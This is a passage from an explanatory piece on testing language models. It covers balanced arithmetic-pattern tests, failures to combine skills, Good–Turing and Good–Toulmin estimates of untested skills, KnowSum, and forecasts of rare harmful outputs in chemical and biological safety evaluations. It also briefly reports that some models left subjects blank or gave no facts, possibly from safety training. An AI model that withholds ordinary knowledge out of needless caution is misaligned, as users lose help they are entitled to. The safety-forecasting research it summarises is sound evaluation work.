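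The usual way to make puzzles is to generate random expressions and keep those with a whole-number answer from 1 to 99. This procedure can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one, and the limit on the answer removes most multiplications and divisions. In one widely used dataset, 36 of the 114 patterns don't fit a solution to any of the 1,000 test puzzles. Park and colleagues instead chose each pattern first, then looked for numbers that fit it. Their test has ten puzzles for each pattern, or 1,140 in all, only 140 more than the other test.

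They trained small language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a similarly balanced set of puzzles, rewarding correct answers. For each pattern, they measured how often answers using it were correct. The table gives averages for four-number patterns whose last step is a division.

| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 91% |
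| Three, then one | 77% | 83% |
| One, then three | 61% | 80% |

The patterns use the same four operations, so separate tests of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division could not have revealed these differences. Park and colleagues suggest that one number followed by three is the hardest pattern because the model has to choose division before writing the complicated part that follows. This pattern was less difficult for the largest model, and models trained on worked examples instead of rewards learned the patterns in a different order.

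Park and colleagues also trained a model of the same kind on the usual puzzles. Its accuracy rose smoothly, but the balanced test showed that it never became reliable on most four-number patterns. When they left A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built from it out of the balanced training set, the model still learned to produce them. So a model won't necessarily fail on a combination that is absent from its training data.

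Other experiments found larger gaps between single and combined skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. On tasks that required merging several intermediate results, its accuracy was near 100% on the single steps but fell quickly to almost zero on the whole task as the problems got longer. Training on whole tasks improved both.

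*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers taught models individual digit operations and record edits, each as a separate block of learned input, without changing the model. When a model applied two of these skills in separate calls, average accuracy was 88% to 100%, depending on the model and task. When it had to apply both in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. Skills that a model learns together in ordinary training are probably less isolated. In the same study, the digit skills combined well with operations that had appeared beside them in training.

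Even a single skill can have rare cases that random sampling misses. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to say which of two four-digit numbers was larger. If a tester draws both numbers at random, only one pair in 900 shares its first three digits, so a test of 1,000 pairs would have about one item that depends entirely on the last digit. The researchers instead made five equal-sized groups of pairs, based on how many leading digits the two numbers were guaranteed to share. They also tested pairs that differed in only one digit, and found that models temporarily got worse at comparing the first digit while learning when to answer "equal".

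Grouping combinations is the practical way to keep such tests short. For the permutation task, a tester could sort items into five groups by how many of their four permutations come from the rarest fifth, then write 14 items for each group. That takes 70 items, whereas equal random sampling would need about 8,750 to get 14 in the all-rare group. The tester would learn how accuracy changes as an item includes more rare skills, but 14 items can't represent all 331,776 sequences in the all-rare group. If the model does badly there, the tester needs further items to tell whether the cause is one missing permutation or the way the model combines permutations.

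## Can skills that no test item has reached be estimated?

A tester who knows how often a skill occurs can calculate the chance that a random test will miss it. But when the tester works from a usage log or a pool of unlabelled questions, they don't know its frequency and may not even know that the skill exists. Biologists have the same problem when they sample animal species, and statisticians have worked on it since the 1940s. Some of their methods need only the number of times each kind appeared in the sample.

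### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 species twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story with the answer that follows from a formula of Good and Toulmin:

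118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

To see why this works, suppose that Corbet catches λ butterflies of some species in two years on average, each independently of the others. The chance that he catches none in the first two years and at least one in a further period t times as long is

e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …).

The chance of catching exactly i butterflies of that species in the first two years is e^(−λ) λ^i / i!. So the right-hand side is t times the chance of catching exactly one, minus t² times the chance of catching exactly two, and so on. Adding this up over all species, and using Φ_i for the number of species that Corbet actually caught i times, gives the *Good–Toulmin estimate* of the number of new species:

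U = t Φ_1 − t² Φ_2 + t³ Φ_3 − …

For another two years, t is 1 and the formula becomes Corbet's sum. Corbet doesn't need to know the λ of any species or how many species exist.

A related formula, the *Good–Turing estimate*, gives the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species as Φ_1/n, where n is the sample size (Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). Corbet's table accounts for at least 2,029 butterflies, so the estimate was at most about 6%.

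The Good–Toulmin estimate is reliable only up to t = 1. For four more years instead of two, t is 2 and the formula predicts 8,388 new species, or −188,220 without its last term. The powers of t magnify small chance variations in the counts, so statisticians shrink the later terms. One common method multiplies term i by the probability that a binomial variable with k trials and success probability 1/(t + 1) is at least i. For Corbet's four years, this gives plausible predictions of 122 new species with k = 7 and 136 with k = 8.

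Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimates of this kind work for any distribution up to a t of roughly log n, which is only about 14 when n is a million, and that no other method can work much beyond that. Their standard is also lenient, because it measures error relative to the number of further draws, which may be far larger than the number of new species.

### Unreached skills in a usage log

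Suppose that use in the 1,000-skill example follows a power law with an exponent of 1, and a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from a log and labels each with its skill. On average, 209 skills appear exactly once and 58 exactly twice. The last row of the table uses the Chao1 estimate, Φ_1²/(2Φ_2), of how many skills are missing from the sample.

| | True value, on average | Estimate from these counts |
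|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that need an unreached skill | 21% | 21% |
| New skills in another 1,000 requests | 166 | 166 |
| All unreached skills | 666 | 374 |

The first two estimates are accurate because they concern the near future. The third is much too low because hundreds of skills are so rare that a sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about them. But a tester often needs to know the share of future requests that will call on skills in the sample. Here that share is four-fifths, even though two-thirds of the skills are missing from the sample.

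The tester can also apply Good–Turing to failures alone. If the model has mastered only the 100 most frequent skills, it will fail about 192 of the 209 skills that appear once in the test. So about 19% of future requests will involve a skill that the model lacks and the test didn't reach.

In this example, the Good–Turing estimate is typically off by about two percentage points. The guarantee for an arbitrary distribution is weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error,

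1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 independent draws and 95% confidence, this is 16 points.

### Why a balanced test can't supply the counts

If a test has 14 items for each listed skill, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is zero because no skill appears exactly once, while with one item per skill the estimate is 100% because every skill does. Both numbers result from the designer's choice of items and don't measure the skills missing from the list. Removing repeated requests from a test also distorts the estimate, because it leaves more skills that appear only once.

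Drawing skills at random from a list lets a tester estimate only the listed skills that weren't drawn. To estimate skills that nobody has listed, the tester needs random draws from a source that includes them, such as a log.

The Good–Turing estimate can still work on a stratified test if the tester draws items at random within each group. The tester applies the estimate to each group separately and can weight the results by each group's share of use. Balancing the test distorts the estimate only when it determines which skills appear and how often.

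The source also has to stay the same. An estimate from last month's log applies to requests like last month's and doesn't account for a new department that starts using the model. *Forking* (2026) applied the method to real text, using counts from training text to estimate how often a context in held-out text would lead to a continuation that had never followed it in training. The estimates closely tracked how the rate of new continuations changed with the frequency of the context, but they were too low. One reason may be that a rare phrase often recurs within a document, so fewer phrases appear only once than if every draw were independent.

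Dependence between skills within a request is less damaging. Many requests call on several skills at once, but the Good–Toulmin formula adds up each skill's contribution separately. Its average prediction therefore stays nearly right as long as the requests themselves are independent and the tester counts how many requests each skill appears in. Skills that appear together do make the estimate noisier. Counting 50 messages from one conversation as 50 separate draws would be a serious mistake, because those messages aren't independent.

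### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, sample from a language model itself instead of a log. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many facts of some type a model knows but hasn't yet mentioned. For mathematical theorems, it has five steps:

1. Send the model the same prompt 30,000 times, each time asking for the names of 20 theorems, including rare ones.
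2. Look up each name in Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and discard those that none of them contains.
3. Merge different names for the same theorem, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use the smoothed Good–Toulmin formula to estimate how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers.

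The disease test made 3,000 requests for 50 names each and checked the answers against the Human Disease Ontology, a public catalogue. The nine models tested are all old now.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
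| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The estimates change some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named appeared only rarely in its answers. DeepSeek-V3 similarly overtakes Gemini 1.5 Flash on diseases.

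Li and colleagues also applied KnowSum to biomedical search and to the variety of models' answers. For search, they gave each model 340 questions and counted the subject keywords on the relevant documents it found. DeepSeek-V3 found the most keywords (2,260), but ChatGPT-3.5 had the highest estimated total, 10,367 compared with DeepSeek-V3's 7,750. For variety, they asked each model 1,000 times for a use for language models and grouped answers with similar meanings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most distinct answers (696), but Mistral-7B had the highest estimated total (3,155).

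To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the theorem and disease data and predicted how many new items it contained. For theorems, the predictions were close to the actual counts when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But the totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times the size of the observed data. That is well beyond the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues' proof offers useful accuracy, because that range grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, which is about 13 for the maximum of 600,000 answers used here.

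Some of the estimated totals are impossible because a subset comes out larger than the set that contains it. Li and colleagues estimated "anatomical diseases" separately, and for Mistral-7B the result was 1,723, compared with 1,276 for all diseases. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimate for theorems is higher than the estimate for theorems, lemmas, laws and other mathematical results combined.

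The weights in the formula help explain this. With k = 8, a typical choice for these data, and t = 100, each theorem seen three times adds about 52 to the estimate and each theorem seen four times subtracts about 65. If a model names one of the theorems seen three times again, the estimated total falls by about 118. Li and colleagues found that the totals depended little on k and levelled off at around t = 80. For any fixed k, the weights approach constants as t grows, so the estimate has to level off whether or not the model has run out of theorems.

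Even a perfect extrapolation would measure what a model tends to say, and a model might never list a theorem that it could state perfectly when asked. All the models kept returning to a few famous theorems, and clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all increased the totals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lists were probably more repetitive than those of a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, which would explain the implausible estimate that the LLaMA model knows over six times as many theorems.

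KnowSum also counts names, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it. They also acknowledge that a machine would have trouble identifying the proof techniques in an answer. A tester couldn't treat a model's list of its skills as evidence that the model has them.

### Open-ended prompts with a reference list

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) also let models choose what to say, but they compare the models' statements with outside sources instead of extrapolating. They asked 20 models for every fact they knew about each of 500 Wikipedia subjects, such as people, places and events. For each subject, they extracted reference facts from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and *recall* is the share of the reference facts that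 the model mentioned.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 35%, with a precision of 39%, while GPT-5.4 had a recall of 26% and a precision of 67%. Much of what the models missed may be knowledge that they have but didn't express. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its recall rose from 17% to 31%. It left 15 subjects blank instead of 90 and gave about 23 facts per subject instead of 11. GPT-5.4 gave no facts for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski think this may come from safety training. In an earlier experiment with OpenAI's models, recall dropped sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and then recovered in later versions. GPT-5.2 was probably just more cautious about what it stated and hadn't lost that much knowledge.

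The reference list is also incomplete. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information in 200 documents. Good–Toulmin is poorly suited to estimating the rest because it assumes random draws, and search engines return documents in order of relevance.

For some subjects a complete list exists, so no estimate is needed. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every member of sets that authoritative sources define in full. The open models they tested scored between 5 and 37 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A complete list also lets the tester see exactly which members are missing.

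### Forecasts of rare behaviour

A different kind of extrapolation starts from a behaviour that the tester can already name. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to do something harmful across many more queries than they test. A single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so a small test may contain no examples. They therefore measure the probability that each query produces the behaviour, which is useful even when it is as low as one in a million.

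They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Through these they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. This means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the factor is 0.75. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

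In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured the probability that several Claude models would give particular harmful answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer shouldn't rely heavily on any single forecast. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being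 too high.

The method was better at forecasting the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a threshold. Those forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, even though the behaviour was too rare for any test query to exceed that threshold.

All this assumes, as Good–Turing does, that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that ordinary rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per request could miss the worst cases. They needed fewer samples to measure these probabilities because they sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighted the results, much as active testing does with items. With estimates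 for enough queries, they could still predict average and worst-case harm on new ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models so that Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the models' highest risk scores more accurately.

For skills, a tester could use the same approach to estimate how badly a model might do on the worst of 100,000 requests, given its probability of failure on 1,000. This would help with failures the tester knows how to recognise, but it wouldn't reveal a kind of task that nobody had thought to grade.

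### Counting skills as if they were species

The boundaries between skills are partly a matter of choice, whereas Corbet could treat the boundaries between butterfly species as fixed. Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests includes five about shift ciphers, each with a different shift. Counting each shift as a separate skill, rather than counting decoding as one skill that appears five times, adds five skills that appear once and raises the Good–Turing estimate by half a percentage point.

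A finer list of skills can never lower the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, because splitting a skill that appears once still leaves one that appears once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) relies on this when it applies Good–Turing to model outputs. It groups outputs by shared words, which leaves many paraphrases in separate groups, so it treats the resulting estimates as upper bounds. A tester could similarly calculate the unseen share under a coarse list and a fine one. If the share is 3% under the coarse list and 5% under the fine one, the choice of list hardly matters. If it rises from 3% to 40%, the tester has probably seen most broad kinds of request but few of their variants.

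### Finding out what is missing

Nobody can write a test item for "the missing 21%", but the estimate becomes more useful when the tester splits it by subject. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 requests concern law, and 40 legal skills appear only once among them. About half of future legal requests will then need a legal skill that the test hasn't reached. If 500 requests concern programming and 25 programming skills appear once, the figure for programming is only 5%. The tester still doesn't know which legal skills are missing, but can look for them by drawing more legal requests, each of which has about an even chance of needing one.

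A tester can also use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop sampling requests. In the 1,000-skill example, the unseen share falls from 21% after 1,000 requests to 5% after about 5,200 and 1% after about 12,700. When a request reveals a new skill, the tester can write more items like it to test the skill properly. A skill too rare to appear in 12,700 requests will stay hidden, however serious a failure would be, unless someone finds it on an outside list or thinks of it themselves.
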